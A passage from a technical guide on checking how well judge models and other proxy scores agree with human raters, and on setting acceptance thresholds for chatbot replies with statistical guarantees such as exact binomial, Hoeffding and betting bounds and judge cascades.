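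A proxy can also do well on average but badly for one group. The same 18 out of 20 could be all 15 harmful replies in English and 3 of the 5 in Spanish. Five cases are too few to establish a difference, since the interval for 3 out of 5 runs from about 15% to 95%. An operator who has reason to worry about a particular language or topic should draw a separate sample for it.

### How well people agree with each other

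Operators need to know how well human raters agree with each other, or they could mistake noise in the ratings for a fault in the proxy. If two raters' scores correlate at 0.39, as for the drawings in *PainterBench*, even a proxy that exactly matched the average opinion of a large panel would correlate at only √0.39, or 0.62, with one rater's scores, and at 0.87 with the average of five raters.

Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judge models, including frontier models released up to April 2026. One test used MT-Bench, in which experts compared pairs of chatbot answers. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest kappa, but it was only 0.51, even though the model agreed with the experts on 84.9% of comparisons. Norman and colleagues attribute the gap to chance agreement, which they estimate at about one third for this dataset. However, correcting 84.9% for that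 much chance agreement gives a kappa of about 0.77. The rest of the gap is probably because their percentage excludes comparisons that the experts called a tie.

A kappa of 0.51 may be about as good as one can expect on MT-Bench. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) found that experts agreed with each other 66% of the time on 120 MT-Bench comparisons, with a kappa of 0.49. The comparison is rough, because the samples and the versions of kappa differ, but it suggests that much of the remaining disagreement is among people. In a similar comparison by RAND, automatic graders of open-ended answers had average errors between 9 and 25 percentage points, and the best grader with a single rubric did at least as well as a small pilot group of non-experts.

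### The alternative annotator test

Calderon and colleagues turned this comparison with people into a formal test of whether a judge model can replace a human rater. The test needs at least three human raters and usually 50 to 100 items.

The test leaves out one person at a time. For each item, the researchers measure how well the judge's rating matches those of the remaining people, and how well the left-out person's rating matches them. Let ρ_f be the share of items on which the judge does at least as well as the left-out person, and ρ_h the share on which the person does at least as well as the judge. Ties count towards both. The judge beats that person if the data show, with statistical significance, that

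ρ_f > ρ_h − ε.

The researchers repeat this for each person, correct for the number of comparisons, and accept the judge if it beats at least half of the people. The allowance ε reflects a machine's lower cost. Calderon and colleagues set it at 0.1 for crowd workers, 0.15 for trained raters and 0.2 for experts.

The choice of ε can decide the result. Suppose the judge matches the others better than the left-out person on 12 of 100 replies, the person does better on 15, and they tie on 73. Then ρ_f is 0.85 and ρ_h is 0.88. The judge wins with ε = 0.2 (p < 0.001) but not with ε = 0.1 (p ≈ 0.09). So the same data would justify replacing an expert but not a crowd worker, because ε is set higher for experts, who cost more. That may be reasonable for a research budget, but an operator screening for serious harm might want ε to be smaller for experts.

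Calderon and colleagues tried the test on ten datasets with six models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro. On nine of the datasets, at least one model passed with some style of prompt. Success also varied within a dataset. When rating images of skin lesions, for example, all the models tested passed on colour but struggled with shape.

The basic version of the test is unreliable when harms are rare. If three people agree perfectly that 2 replies in 100 are harmful, a judge that calls every reply harmless has a ρ_f of 0.98 and a ρ_h of 1. It passes easily even with ε = 0.1, although it would be useless as a gate. Calderon and colleagues offer a modified test for unbalanced labels, which an operator looking for rare harms should use.

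In *AltRA-Test*, Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026) address another limitation of the original test, which needs the same people to rate every item. They repeatedly draw a sample of items with three human ratings each, swap one rating for the judge's, and measure how much agreement within the panel changes. A judge passes if the data show that it raises disagreement by less than 10%. Their measure of agreement, Krippendorff's alpha, corrects for chance agreement, which helps with rare harms. In the example of 2 harmful replies in 100, swapping in the judge that never flags anything would reduce alpha from 1 to about 0.49, so the judge would fail.

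Omar and colleagues tested 18 models on 20 datasets. With one standard prompt, judges passed in 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset. The number rose to 95 when each judge used its best prompt, but it is somewhat inflated because the researchers chose the best prompt using the same test results. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, passing on 16 of the 20 datasets with at least one prompt. On one image dataset with known right answers, 8 of the 9 combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as people passed, and none of the 36 less accurate ones did.

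Their results for DICES-350, a set of conversations that people rated for safety, show why groups need separate checks. Four judges passed when the researchers pooled all the raters. When they ran the test within each of 13 demographic groups, Gemma 3 12B passed in every group, but the other three failed among Latinx raters. Agreement among all the raters was only 0.20, the lowest level at which Omar and colleagues recommend using the test. In their simulations, a judge that answered at random began to pass once human agreement fell below 0.1.

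Neither test can detect a mistake that the judge and the human raters share. A pass also shows only that the judge could replace one member of a human panel, not that it could replace the whole panel. If an operator then builds a calibration set from the judge's ratings, any guarantee applies to the risk as the judge would rate it, and carries over to human ratings only as far as the judge and people agree.

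### How reliable are current judges?

Operators often run a judge twice to see whether it gives the same verdict. This is worth doing, but a judge can be consistently wrong. In the study by Norman and colleagues, Qwen3 8B had a test–retest reliability of 0.992, yet it chose the answer in one position about 69% of the time, even though the researchers had shown each pair in both orders. Gemini 2.5 Flash had a similar but smaller bias, and Claude Opus 4.6 had almost none.

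Performance on one task also poorly predicted performance on another. Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth of the 21 judges by kappa on MT-Bench but twentieth on JudgeBench, where the labels record which answer is objectively correct. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were in the top three on both, with JudgeBench kappas of 0.88 and 0.84. So the best recent judges can identify correct answers very well but have much lower kappas on questions of preference, where people also disagree with each other.

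Dev and colleagues tested judges by changing the text in controlled ways. Some changes, such as extra blank lines or a paraphrase, should not affect the verdict. Others, such as rewriting a harmless reply so that it breaks the rules, should reverse it. They tried four judges on each of four benchmarks, which covered misuse, harmful content, essay marking and the behaviour of AI agents. No judge was reliable across all of them.

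On HarmBench, a benchmark of harmful content, the judges gave the intended verdict for only 68% of exact copies of the replies. After changes of layout, they gave it for 50% to 62%, depending on the change. Much of the apparent failure after layout changes was therefore disagreement with the original label, not sensitivity to formatting.

In the test on AI agents, the researchers inserted rule violations into 16 records of an agent's work. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick each caught 14, and Claude Opus 4.5 caught 11, a difference that could easily be chance. Most of the study's tests had only 10 to 16 items, so its method is more useful than its ranking of judges. An operator can apply the same changes to a few dozen replies from the deployed chatbot and count how many cross the threshold when they should not.

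### An accurate judge can still misrank models

Operators also use proxies to compare chatbots, such as when deciding whether a new version is better than the old one. A proxy that agrees closely with the truth can still rank them wrongly. In *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier*, Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025) marked other models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, using GPT-4's answers as the answer key. GPT-4 was right on 84% of the questions, but the resulting ranking was badly distorted.

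Suppose, for example, that a judge answers 100 yes-or-no questions and gets 84 right. Model A gets the same 84 right and 5 more, while model B gets the same 84 right and 10 more. B is better, with 94 correct answers to A's 89. But if the judge's answers are used as the answer key, each model loses a mark whenever it is right and the judge is wrong, so A scores 95 and B scores 90. Dorner and colleagues prove that the ranking is completely reversed in this way whenever the models under test are right on every yes-or-no question that the judge gets right, and on some that it gets wrong.

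The 84% case was partly artificial, because the researchers created some of the models by correcting a share of Claude Sonnet's wrong answers. They also ranked ten real models using the answers of Llama 3 70B, which was 79% accurate. That ranking was very different from the true one, though not fully reversed.

If a proxy agrees with the truth on a share r of cases, it can overstate or understate a model's score by as much as 1 − r. At 84% agreement, the error can be 16 points in either direction, so in the worst case only models that differ by more than 32 points are certain to be ranked correctly. Real errors may be much more similar across models, and then the ranking would still be correct. An operator can check this by having people rate a sample from each chatbot and comparing the proxy's sensitivity and specificity on the two samples.

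### Stated confidence and human agreement

Many judges can give a confidence along with each verdict, and it is tempting to accept verdicts with a confidence of, say, 90% and send the rest to people. The standard way to check such numbers is expected calibration error (ECE). The researcher sorts the verdicts into bins by confidence and computes

ECE = Σ_b (n_b / N) × |acc_b − conf_b|,

where bin b holds n_b of the N verdicts, acc_b is the share of them that are right, and conf_b is their average confidence. If a judge is 90% confident on a group of verdicts and people agree with 70% of them, that group has a gap of 20 points.

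ECE helps the operator judge whether a score can be read as a probability, but it does not measure whether the score separates good outputs from bad. In the worked example, a program that gave every reply a 2% chance of being harmful would have an ECE of zero and would be useless as a gate. Because ECE is an average, it can also be low when the scores near the threshold are far off. If 950 of 1,000 outputs have perfectly calibrated scores and the 50 nearest the threshold are off by 40 points, ECE is 2 points.

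*Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) compares the confidence of older judge models with the majority preference of human raters. On AlpacaEval, a benchmark of chatbot answers, GPT-4-turbo agreed with the majority on 72% of comparisons. Its expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.217 when confidence was the probability it assigned to its verdict, and 0.215 when it stated its confidence directly. It was generally too confident in both cases.

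Their alternative, simulated annotators, is meant to reproduce the disagreement within a panel of people. For each of five human raters, the researchers put five of that person's past choices into the prompt and had the model judge the new pair of answers. They averaged the probabilities for each answer across the five runs and used the larger average as the confidence. If the runs disagree, the confidence is low. This reduced the ECE to 0.095. AUROC, which here measures how well confidence separates right verdicts from wrong ones, rose from 0.64 to 0.72.

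Most of the method's benefit appears to come from something other than imitating individual people, despite its name. When Jung and colleagues replaced the raters' choices with random ones, the ECE was 0.113. About 85% of the improvement therefore remained without any real information about the raters, perhaps because averaging several runs with different examples makes the model's confidence less extreme. For summaries of online posts, about 75% remained. Real choices helped further, and the majority's choices worked nearly as well as individual ones, which is useful when an operator has no record of who gave which rating.

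Later models have also been overconfident. In *Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Tian, Han and colleagues (2025) asked 14 models to judge pairs of answers from JudgeBench and state their confidence. The expected calibration error ranged from about 12 points for Qwen3-235B and DeepSeek-R1 to 74 for Mistral Nemo, with GPT-4o at 39. These figures compare confidence with objective correctness, so calibration against human preferences could be better or worse.

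If a threshold takes such confidence at face value, the accepted verdicts can fall short of the intended agreement with people. In one experiment in *Margin-Adaptive Confidence Ranking for Reliable LLM Judgement* (2026), the researchers wanted at least 85% agreement and accepted GPT-4's verdicts whenever its confidence was at least 85%. On two of the four datasets, none of the random test samples reached the target. Jung and colleagues avoid this problem by using human ratings to choose the threshold, so they can guarantee a level of agreement among the verdicts they accept.

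### Correcting the scores

An operator who finds that a proxy is overconfident can correct its scores after the fact. A simple method is temperature scaling, which divides the log-odds of each score s by a constant T:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = ln(s / (1 − s)) / T.

With T = 2, a score of 0.9 becomes 0.75 and a score of 0.6 becomes 0.55. The operator chooses the T that best fits a set of labelled cases. Platt scaling, which produced the probability curve in the study by Terven and colleagues, also fits a constant that shifts all the log-odds up or down.

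Like that curve, temperature scaling changes nothing for a gate that uses one score, as long as the operator moves the threshold to match, here from 0.9 to 0.75. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) states the general result that any strictly increasing transformation leaves AUROC unchanged. A good AUROC is therefore no evidence that the scores are usable as probabilities. Isotonic regression, another common method, can make the gate slightly worse. It fits a step function, which gives many different scores the same corrected value, so the operator can no longer set a threshold between them.

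A correction can improve a gate if it uses information besides the score. For example, if a judge overrates long answers, a correction that includes length can lower their scores relative to those of short answers. This reorders the outputs and changes which ones pass. *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments* (2025) proposes modelling the differences between people and judges in this way when human ratings are scarce. The corrected score is a new proxy, so its threshold needs new human ratings.

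Correction also matters when the operator combines several judges, because it can change which reply has the higher average score even when each judge's own ordering stays the same. Suppose judge A gives two replies harm scores of 0.95 and 0.60, while judge B gives them 0.40 and 0.70. The first reply has the higher average, 0.675 to 0.65. If A is overconfident and its scores should be 0.65 and 0.52, the averages become 0.525 and 0.61, and the second reply now has the higher one.

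Li (2026), in *Calibrate, Don't Curate*, argues that with such corrections an operator should often keep weak judges instead of using only the most accurate ones. A judge that is right 30% of the time on yes-or-no questions is as informative as one that is right 70% of the time, because the operator can reverse its verdicts. Weak judges may also disagree with the others on difficult cases, which suggests that the combined confidence should be lower.

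Li compared full panels of 38 to 174 judges with the five most accurate judges in each, applying the same correction to both. The full panel gave better probabilities on all four benchmarks. On RewardBench 2, for example, its average log loss (a penalty for giving the right answer a low probability) was 0.006, against 0.013 for the top five. Those losses correspond to typical probabilities of about 99.4% and 98.7% for the right answer, so the practical gain was small. Li fitted the corrections on half of each benchmark, or about 175 to 1,500 labelled pairs. An operator with only a hundred ratings might not learn enough about each judge to benefit.

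A correction may not carry over to a new task either. Afrin and Shihab fitted corrections for 13 judges on one kind of task, such as arithmetic, and applied them to another, such as writing code. Platt scaling made matters worse in 34% of these transfers, while temperature scaling fitted on 16 labelled cases from the new task did so in 9%. The labels came from automatic rules instead of people, and each comparison used only 24 test cases. Still, the pattern over many transfers suggests that a few labels from the right task can be more useful than a correction fitted on a different one.

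## Setting a threshold that limits the average error

An operator who has found a suitable proxy can use the reserved human ratings to set its threshold. If the target is that at most 5% of accepted replies are bad, it is safer to require an upper confidence bound on that rate to be within 5% than to require this only of the rate observed in the calibration replies. A threshold can meet the weaker requirement by chance, and choosing the most lenient threshold that meets it makes this more likely, so the true rate will often be above 5%.

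### Searching from the strictest threshold

Suppose the proxy is a toxicity score, so that a lower threshold is stricter, and people have rated 500 replies as good or bad. The operator wants 95% confidence that at most 5% of accepted replies are bad. The search has five steps:

1. Before looking at the ratings, write down a list of thresholds from the strictest to the most lenient.
2. At the strictest threshold, count the accepted replies, n, and the bad ones among them, k.
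3. Compute an upper confidence bound on the true share of bad replies among accepted ones.
4. If the bound is no higher than α, move to the next threshold and repeat.
5. Stop the first time the bound exceeds α, and use the last threshold that passed.

When each reply is simply good or bad, the operator can use the exact binomial bound, also called the Clopper–Pearson bound. It is the largest rate R for which

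P( Bin(n, R) ≤ k ) ≥ δ,

where Bin(n, R) is the number of bad replies in a random sample of n when the true rate is R. For 6 bad replies in 300, the bound is 3.9%. If the true rate were any higher than that, a sample of 300 would contain so few bad replies less than 5% of the time.

| Threshold λ | Accepted | Bad | Observed rate | 95% upper bound | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 100 | 1 | 1.0% | 4.7% | Pass |
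| 0.20 | 200 | 3 | 1.5% | 3.8% | Pass |
| 0.30 | 300 | 6 | 2.0% | 3.9% | Pass |
| 0.40 | 350 | 12 | 3.4% | 5.5% | Fail, so stop |
| 0.50 | 420 | 13 | 3.1% | 4.9% | Not tested |

The operator uses a threshold of 0.30, which accepts 60% of the replies. At 0.40 the observed rate is 3.4%, but the true rate could plausibly be 5.5%. A threshold of 0.50 would have passed, but the search stops before reaching it.

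The search can also stop too soon if the first threshold accepts very few replies. If it accepts only 20, the search will end without certifying any threshold even if all 20 are good, because a 5% target needs 59 clean ratings. The operator can use the proxy scores, but not the human ratings, to choose a starting threshold that accepts about 100 replies.

### Why stopping at the first failure avoids a penalty

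Each test has up to a 5% chance of passing a threshold whose true error rate is too high. An operator who tests many thresholds and picks the most lenient one that passes is more likely to make this mistake. In 20 independent tests of thresholds that are all slightly too lenient, the chance of at least one mistake would be about 64%. In practice, the tests aren't independent because the thresholds accept many of the same replies, so the chance is lower, but it can still be well above 5%.

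The usual remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides δ by the number of tests. With 100 thresholds on the list, each would have to pass at 99.95% confidence. The bound for 6 bad replies in 300 would then rise from 3.9% to 6.2%, and the threshold of 0.30 would fail.

Stopping at the first failure makes this correction unnecessary. Statisticians call the method fixed-sequence testing, and *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (Kotte, 2026) gives a short proof that it works. Because the search starts at the strictest threshold and stops at the first failure, it can choose an unsafe threshold (one whose true risk exceeds α) only if the first unsafe threshold on the list passes its test. The chance of that is at most δ, so the chance of choosing any unsafe threshold is also at most δ, however long the list is.

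The error rate among accepted outputs does not always rise as the threshold loosens, and the proof does not assume that it does. But the operator has to test the thresholds in order and stop at the first failure. Trying 0.50 after 0.40 has failed would lose the guarantee. Each threshold added to the list is also another point where an unlucky sample can end the search early, which is a drawback of very long lists.

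### Which bound to use

The exact binomial bound is the natural choice for ratings of good or bad. It does not apply when the rating is a fraction, such as the average toxicity that several people assigned to a reply. Hoeffding's bound works for any rating between 0 and 1:

r̂ + √( ln(1/δ) / (2n) ),

where r̂ is the average rating of the accepted replies. For an average of 2% over 300 replies it gives 9.1%, so it would reject the threshold of 0.30 in the example. The bound is so high because it allows for ratings that vary as much as possible.

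The empirical Bernstein bound uses the observed variance of the ratings, σ̂²:

r̂ + √( 2σ̂² ln(2/δ) / n ) + 7 ln(2/δ) / (3(n − 1)).

The last term doesn't depend on the variance, and it shrinks as n grows. Suppose 600 accepted replies have an average toxicity of 0.02 and a standard deviation of 0.05. The Bernstein bound on the average toxicity is then 0.040, while Hoeffding's is 0.070.

A newer method uses betting. The operator starts with imaginary wealth of 1 and bets on each rating r in turn. Each bet multiplies the wealth by 1 + κ(α − r), where κ is the size of the bet. If the true average is α or more, these bets make no money on average, and the chance of ever reaching a wealth of 1/δ is at most δ. Reaching 20 is therefore enough to pass at 95% confidence. Kotte adjusts κ to the ratings seen so far and caps it at 0.5.

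| Method | Ratings it can use | Upper bound for 6 bad in 300 | Perfect ratings needed to pass at α = 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact binomial | Good or bad | 3.9% | 59 |
| Betting, as in Kotte | Anything from 0 to 1 | None, only pass or fail | 123 |
| Empirical Bernstein | Anything from 0 to 1 | 7.1% | 174 |
| Hoeffding | Anything from 0 to 1 | 9.1% | 600 |

For fractional ratings and a strict target, the betting and Bernstein bounds are usually better than Hoeffding's, and betting has the larger advantage when ratings are scarce. Hoeffding's bound can do better when the ratings vary widely and the target is loose. Kotte shows that at 90% confidence, a slightly more cautious version of Hoeffding's bound can do better only for targets above about 17%. The Hoeffding–Bentkus bound, which combines two inequalities, is never looser than that version and also works with fractional ratings.

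An operator can also convert fractional ratings to yes-or-no labels, for example by counting a reply as bad if its average toxicity exceeds 0.5. The exact bound then applies, but it limits the share of bad replies instead of the average toxicity across all replies. Either way, the operator should choose the bound before looking at the ratings, because trying several and keeping the most favourable one makes it more likely that the true value exceeds the bound.

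### Judges that can decline

Jung and colleagues used this search to decide when to trust a judge model that compares two texts. A verdict counts as an error if it differs from what most human raters chose. The proxy score is the judge's confidence, estimated with simulated annotators, so a higher threshold is stricter here.

One experiment used TL;DR, a dataset of summaries of online posts. The target was 90% agreement with people, at 90% confidence. The researchers randomly split the data 1,000 times, each time using 500 human labels for calibration and other cases for testing.

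| Method | Cases judged | Runs with at least 90% agreement |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo, accepting every verdict | 100% | 0% |
| GPT-4-turbo, accepting verdicts with stated 90% confidence or more | 89.6% | 42.0% |
| GPT-4-turbo, threshold set on the observed error rate | 57.7% | 47.5% |
| Cascade of three judges, thresholds set on the upper bound | 55.7% | 90.8% |

The threshold set on the observed rate missed the target in about half the runs because it sits where the sample error is just under 10%, so the true error is about as likely to be above 10% as below. The cascade met the target far more often while judging only two percentage points fewer cases. Some of this improvement may come from the extra judges rather than the upper bound, but the table has no result for GPT-4-turbo alone with the upper bound, so the two effects can't be separated.

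A cascade uses cheaper judges first. Mistral-7B judges each case and, if its confidence is below its threshold, passes the case to GPT-3.5-turbo, which can pass it on to GPT-4-turbo. If GPT-4-turbo's confidence is also too low, the cascade abstains. Jung and colleagues set the first judge's threshold on all the labelled cases, the second judge's on the cases the first passed on, and so on. Each of the three searches has at most a δ/3 chance of choosing an unsafe threshold, so the chance that at least one threshold is unsafe is at most δ. If all three are safe, the cascade's overall error rate is within the limit too, because it is a weighted average of the three judges' error rates on the cases they decide.

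The two cheaper judges made 56.5% of the accepted verdicts on TL;DR. GPT-4-turbo still had to evaluate about 69% of all cases, because it also received those on which the cascade finally abstained. Estimating the cost of a cascade therefore requires counting all calls to each judge, including those that don't produce an accepted verdict.

On Chatbot Arena, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, people agreed with GPT-4's verdicts 77.8% of the time. A cascade without GPT-4 reached a target of 80% agreement in 90.8% of runs, at 12.6% of the cost of using GPT-4 for every case, by leaving 31.7% of the cases unjudged. In a separate check with a target of 90%, people agreed with each other less on the cases a cascade left unjudged (81.5%) than on those it judged (90.2%). The guarantee therefore covers an easier set of cases than the full dataset, and an operator should not quote the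 80% as the judges' accuracy on all cases.

### Searching for evidence before abstaining

A judge model may abstain on a case because it lacks a fact that it could look up. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) lets judge models search the web before abstaining. The judge first uses its own knowledge to decide whether an answer is correct. If its uncertainty exceeds a threshold t₁, it reads three search results and tries again. It abstains if its uncertainty then exceeds a second threshold, t₂.

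The researchers tested four judges on four sets of 2,000 factual questions, using half of each set for calibration. The table shows the share of cases that one judge, Qwen3-8B, accepted at a target error rate of 20% and 95% confidence.

| Dataset | Own knowledge only | With search | With search, after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 59% | 100% | 93% |
| PopQA | 3% | 100% | 100% |
| HotpotQA | 5% | 74% | 30% |
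| NQ-Open | 7% | 82% | 5% |

The stated guarantee requires the correction in the last column. To get the figures for search, Badshah and colleagues tried every pair of thresholds and kept the passing pair that accepted the most cases. Their proof covers a pair chosen in advance, not the best of up to a million pairs. A Bonferroni correction restores the guarantee, but on NQ-Open the judge then accepts fewer cases than it did without search.

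The uncorrected thresholds kept the average error at or below the target in every combination of judge, answering model and dataset. This is encouraging, but an average over 100 random splits does not show how many individual splits exceeded the target. The true loss from a valid search should be smaller than the table suggests, because neighbouring pairs accept nearly the same cases and the Bonferroni correction does not account for this overlap. An operator could avoid most of the loss by choosing in advance a single sequence of pairs to test, for instance by loosening both thresholds together, and stopping at the first failure.

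The search results also account for only part of the gains. When the researchers gave Qwen3-8B the second prompt without search results, the judge accepted 57% of HotpotQA cases, up from 5%. Adding the search results raised this to 74%. The labels came from another language model that compared each answer with a reference answer, so the experiment measures agreement with that model rather than with people.

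### Combining several judges

*Multi-Expert Conformal Risk Control for Pairwise LLM Judging in Open-Ended Dialogue* (Cheng, Dai and colleagues, 2026) studied panels of three judge models that vote on which of two chatbot replies is better. A judge does not vote for either reply if its confidence is below its threshold, and the panel abstains unless at least two judges agree. Three human annotators had labelled 1,800 pairs of replies, drawn equally from three dialogue datasets.

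One threshold for the whole panel works badly if the judges use different scales. A confidence score that is high for one judge may be ordinary for another, and a judge that rarely gives high scores would almost never vote. If each judge has its own threshold, the panel can still exceed the error limit set for each judge. When the researchers limited each judge's errors to 10% of cases and then combined the votes, the panel's error rate was between 11.8% and 15.4%, because they had not calibrated the combined vote.

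Their solution, called MC³, keeps only the ratios between the separate thresholds. For example, if the thresholds are 0.05, 0.10 and 0.20, the method multiplies all three by the same number, t, and searches for the smallest t that keeps the panel's errors within the limit. On MSC, a dataset of long-running social chats, the panel accepted 46.2% of cases this way, compared with 39.6% for the better of two methods that used a shared threshold.

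The proof treats the proportions as fixed, although the algorithm estimates them from the same ratings it uses to choose t. An operator who wants a strict guarantee should estimate the proportions from separate ratings.

The guarantee is also weaker than the one from the step-by-step search, because it limits the error only on average over possible calibration sets. Cheng and colleagues accept a threshold if

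(k + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α,

where k is the number of wrong verdicts among all n calibration cases. With 300 cases and α = 10%, this allows 29 errors. The exact binomial bound at 95% confidence allows only 21. The looser rule lets the panel judge more cases, but an operator who calibrates only once has little protection against an unlucky sample.

### Limiting the expected share of bad outputs

*Conformal Alignment* also controls an average, but it works on a batch of new outputs instead of setting one threshold for all future use. For example, a hospital might have 100 machine-written X-ray reports and want to know which ones it can pass to doctors without a radiologist checking them first.

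The method begins by splitting the labelled reports in two. It trains a model on one part to predict whether a report is good, and keeps the other part for calibration. For each new report it then computes

p = (1 + b) / (n + 1),

where n is the number of calibration reports and b is the number of bad ones whose predicted quality is at least as high as the new report's. A small p means that few bad reports look this good.

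The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, a standard method for testing many hypotheses, uses these values to select reports. It sorts the m new reports by p, finds the largest k for which the k-th smallest value is at most αk/m, and selects the k reports with the smallest values. Suppose m = 100, α = 5%, and 20 reports have a p of 0.01 or less. The limit for k = 20 is 0.05 × 20/100 = 0.01, so the procedure can select all 20. On average, at most about one bad report in a batch of 100 would have a p this small, and one bad report among the 20 selected is an error rate of 5%.

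The batch method limits the expected share of bad reports among those selected, known as the false discovery rate. This is an average over batches, so it can be 5% when half the selected reports in one batch are bad and nine other batches have no bad reports. A batch with no selected reports counts as zero, so if half of all batches have none selected, the others can average 10%. The step-by-step search gives 95% confidence that the long-run error rate is within the target. An operator who calibrates once and then serves millions of users will usually prefer that guarantee, while the batch method suits someone who repeatedly screens new material with fresh calibration data.

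In the experiments, a few hundred labelled examples were usually enough. With a target of 5%, the method selected about half of LLaMA-2-13B-chat's correct answers to trivia questions, but almost none of those from the weaker OPT-13B. It selected a smaller share of the good X-ray reports than of the good trivia answers. In both tests, software decided which outputs were good by comparing their wording or medical findings with a human reference. The researchers note that the software's rating of an X-ray report can differ from a person's.

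### How much the operator must reject

Every method so far can meet its target by rejecting outputs, and simple arithmetic shows the least an operator will have to reject. Let μ be the base risk, which is the average loss if the chatbot sends everything, and let M be the largest possible loss for one output. If the chatbot accepts a share p of outputs with an average loss of at most α, they contribute at most αp to the total. The rejected outputs contribute at most M each, or M(1 − p) together. So

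μ ≤ αp + M(1 − p),

and rearranging gives the minimum abstention rate when μ is above α:

1 − p ≥ (μ − α) / (M − α).

Kotte applies this to a 72-billion-parameter model that had a base risk of 0.24 when finding names in news text. With α = 0.10 and M = 1, the model must abstain on at least 0.14/0.90, or 15.6%, of inputs. A 3-billion-parameter model with a base risk of 0.42 must abstain on at least 35.6%.

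Suppose 24 of every 100 outputs are completely wrong and the rest are perfect. Rejecting 15.6 of the wrong ones leaves 8.4 wrong among 84.4, or about 10%. Reaching this minimum requires a proxy that never rejects an output while accepting a worse one. It also requires losses to be concentrated in a few outputs. If every output had a loss of 0.24, no selection could lower the average to 0.10, and the operator would have to reject everything.

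Real proxies abstain much more often than the minimum. In tests by Jung and colleagues, GPT-4-turbo with simulated annotators agreed with people on 78.8% of TL;DR comparisons, so the minimum abstention for 90% agreement is 12.4%. Even setting the threshold on the observed error rate meant abstaining on 42.3% of comparisons. The formula is therefore most useful for ruling out a plan early. If an operator can send only 10% of cases to staff and the minimum is 15.6%, calibration cannot meet the target, and the operator needs a better model or a looser target.

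### If abstention counts as zero loss

If the target applies to the average loss over all prompts, and each abstention counts as zero loss, the minimum abstention rate becomes (μ − α)/M. The accepted outputs can then contribute up to α to that average, whatever share of prompts they make up. For the same base risk and target, the minimum falls from 15.6% to 14%.

The difference is larger when the proxy is poor. If its scores are pure noise, no threshold can lower the error rate among accepted outputs from 24% to 10%, but rejecting 58% of outputs lowers the error rate over all prompts to 10%.

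In the worked example with 500 rated replies, the threshold of 0.50 accepted 13 bad ones. Thirteen errors in 500 prompts give an upper bound of 4.1% on the average error. The threshold of 0.40 also passes, so the operator could accept 84% of replies instead of 60% with the same data.

Cheng and colleagues use this definition, so their 10% limit is easy to misread as a limit on the share of verdicts that are wrong. On MSC, a panel of different judges with a shared threshold accepted 36.4% of the pairs and gave wrong verdicts on 8.3% of all pairs. About 23% of its verdicts were therefore wrong.

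### If the chatbot can try again

A chatbot can also generate a new reply when the proxy rejects the first one. If each reply had an independent 15.6% chance of rejection, the first two replies would both be rejected 2.4% of the time, and the first three 0.4% of the time. The minimum abstention rate would still apply to individual replies, but few users would go without an answer.

This works less well when failures depend on the prompt. If the chatbot always fails on 24% of prompts and never on the others, retrying does not help, and it still has to decline at least 15.6% of prompts to meet the target.

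Retrying until a reply passes can also make a safe threshold unsafe. Suppose half of all prompts are easy and half are hard. On easy prompts, 90% of replies pass the threshold, and 1% of those are bad. On hard prompts, only 10% pass, and 30% of those are bad. With one attempt per prompt, 90% of accepted replies are to easy prompts, and the overall error rate is 3.9%. If the same chatbot keeps trying until a reply passes the same threshold, half of the accepted replies are to hard prompts, and the error rate rises to 15.5%.

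The operator therefore has to calibrate the whole procedure, including the retries. One way is to generate a fixed number of replies to each calibration prompt, say 32, and keep them in order. At each threshold, the chatbot would send the first reply that passes, so people need to rate only the replies it would send at some threshold on the list. If the scores of the 32 replies are independent draws from the same distribution, people rate about four replies per prompt on average. The search then proceeds as before, using these replies instead of single attempts.

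### How often the search succeeds

Kotte tested how often a search like this finds any acceptable threshold, using six open-weight models and eight datasets. The tasks included finding names in text, answering questions and extracting data into a fixed format. The 716 configurations each combined a model, a dataset, a confidence score and one of four targets between 5% and 20%. The confidence level was 90%, and the labels came from the datasets' reference answers.

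| Bound | Certified, of 716 | Low-variance cases certified, of 88 | High-variance cases certified, of 628 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding | 51 (7.1%) | 47 | 4 |
| Empirical Bernstein | 72 (10.1%) | 65 | 7 |
| Betting | 80 (11.2%) | 72 | 8 |

None of the thresholds that passed exceeded its target on the test data in the main run, and over five random splits only 1 of the 409 thresholds certified by betting did. That is far below the 10% that the confidence level allows, which suggests that the bounds were more cautious than necessary. The comparison did not include the exact binomial bound, although it would have suited the tasks with right-or-wrong answers.

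Most of the successes came from data extraction, where the average base risk was only 3.3%. On the other datasets it ranged from 33% to 80%, well above every target. A high base risk makes a model abstain more often, but it does not by itself stop a search from finding a threshold, so something else must explain why so few searches succeeded.

Weak confidence scores are one likely reason. On several datasets, the probability-based scores were barely better than chance at separating good outputs from bad ones. Agreement among ten repeated answers did best on seven of the eight datasets, with an AUROC as high as 0.82 for questions. Combining the scores improved the ranking of outputs slightly on average, but every configuration that could be certified with combined scores could also be certified with a single score.

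Another reason may be that the search began at the strictest threshold that accepted at least 20 calibration outputs. With exactly 20 outputs, all three tests would fail at every target in the study, even if none contained an error, and the search would stop. It could continue only if the first threshold accepted many more outputs, for example because many shared the top score. Starting at a looser threshold could well have certified more configurations from the same data.

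## Setting a threshold that limits the worst outcomes

A threshold that keeps average harm within a target can still let through a few very harmful replies. Suppose every reply from chatbot A has a toxicity of 0.05, while 95% of chatbot B's replies have a toxicity of 0 and the other 5% have a toxicity of 1, the maximum. Few people would object to A's replies, but both chatbots average 0.05, so any limit on average toxicity that allows A also allows B.

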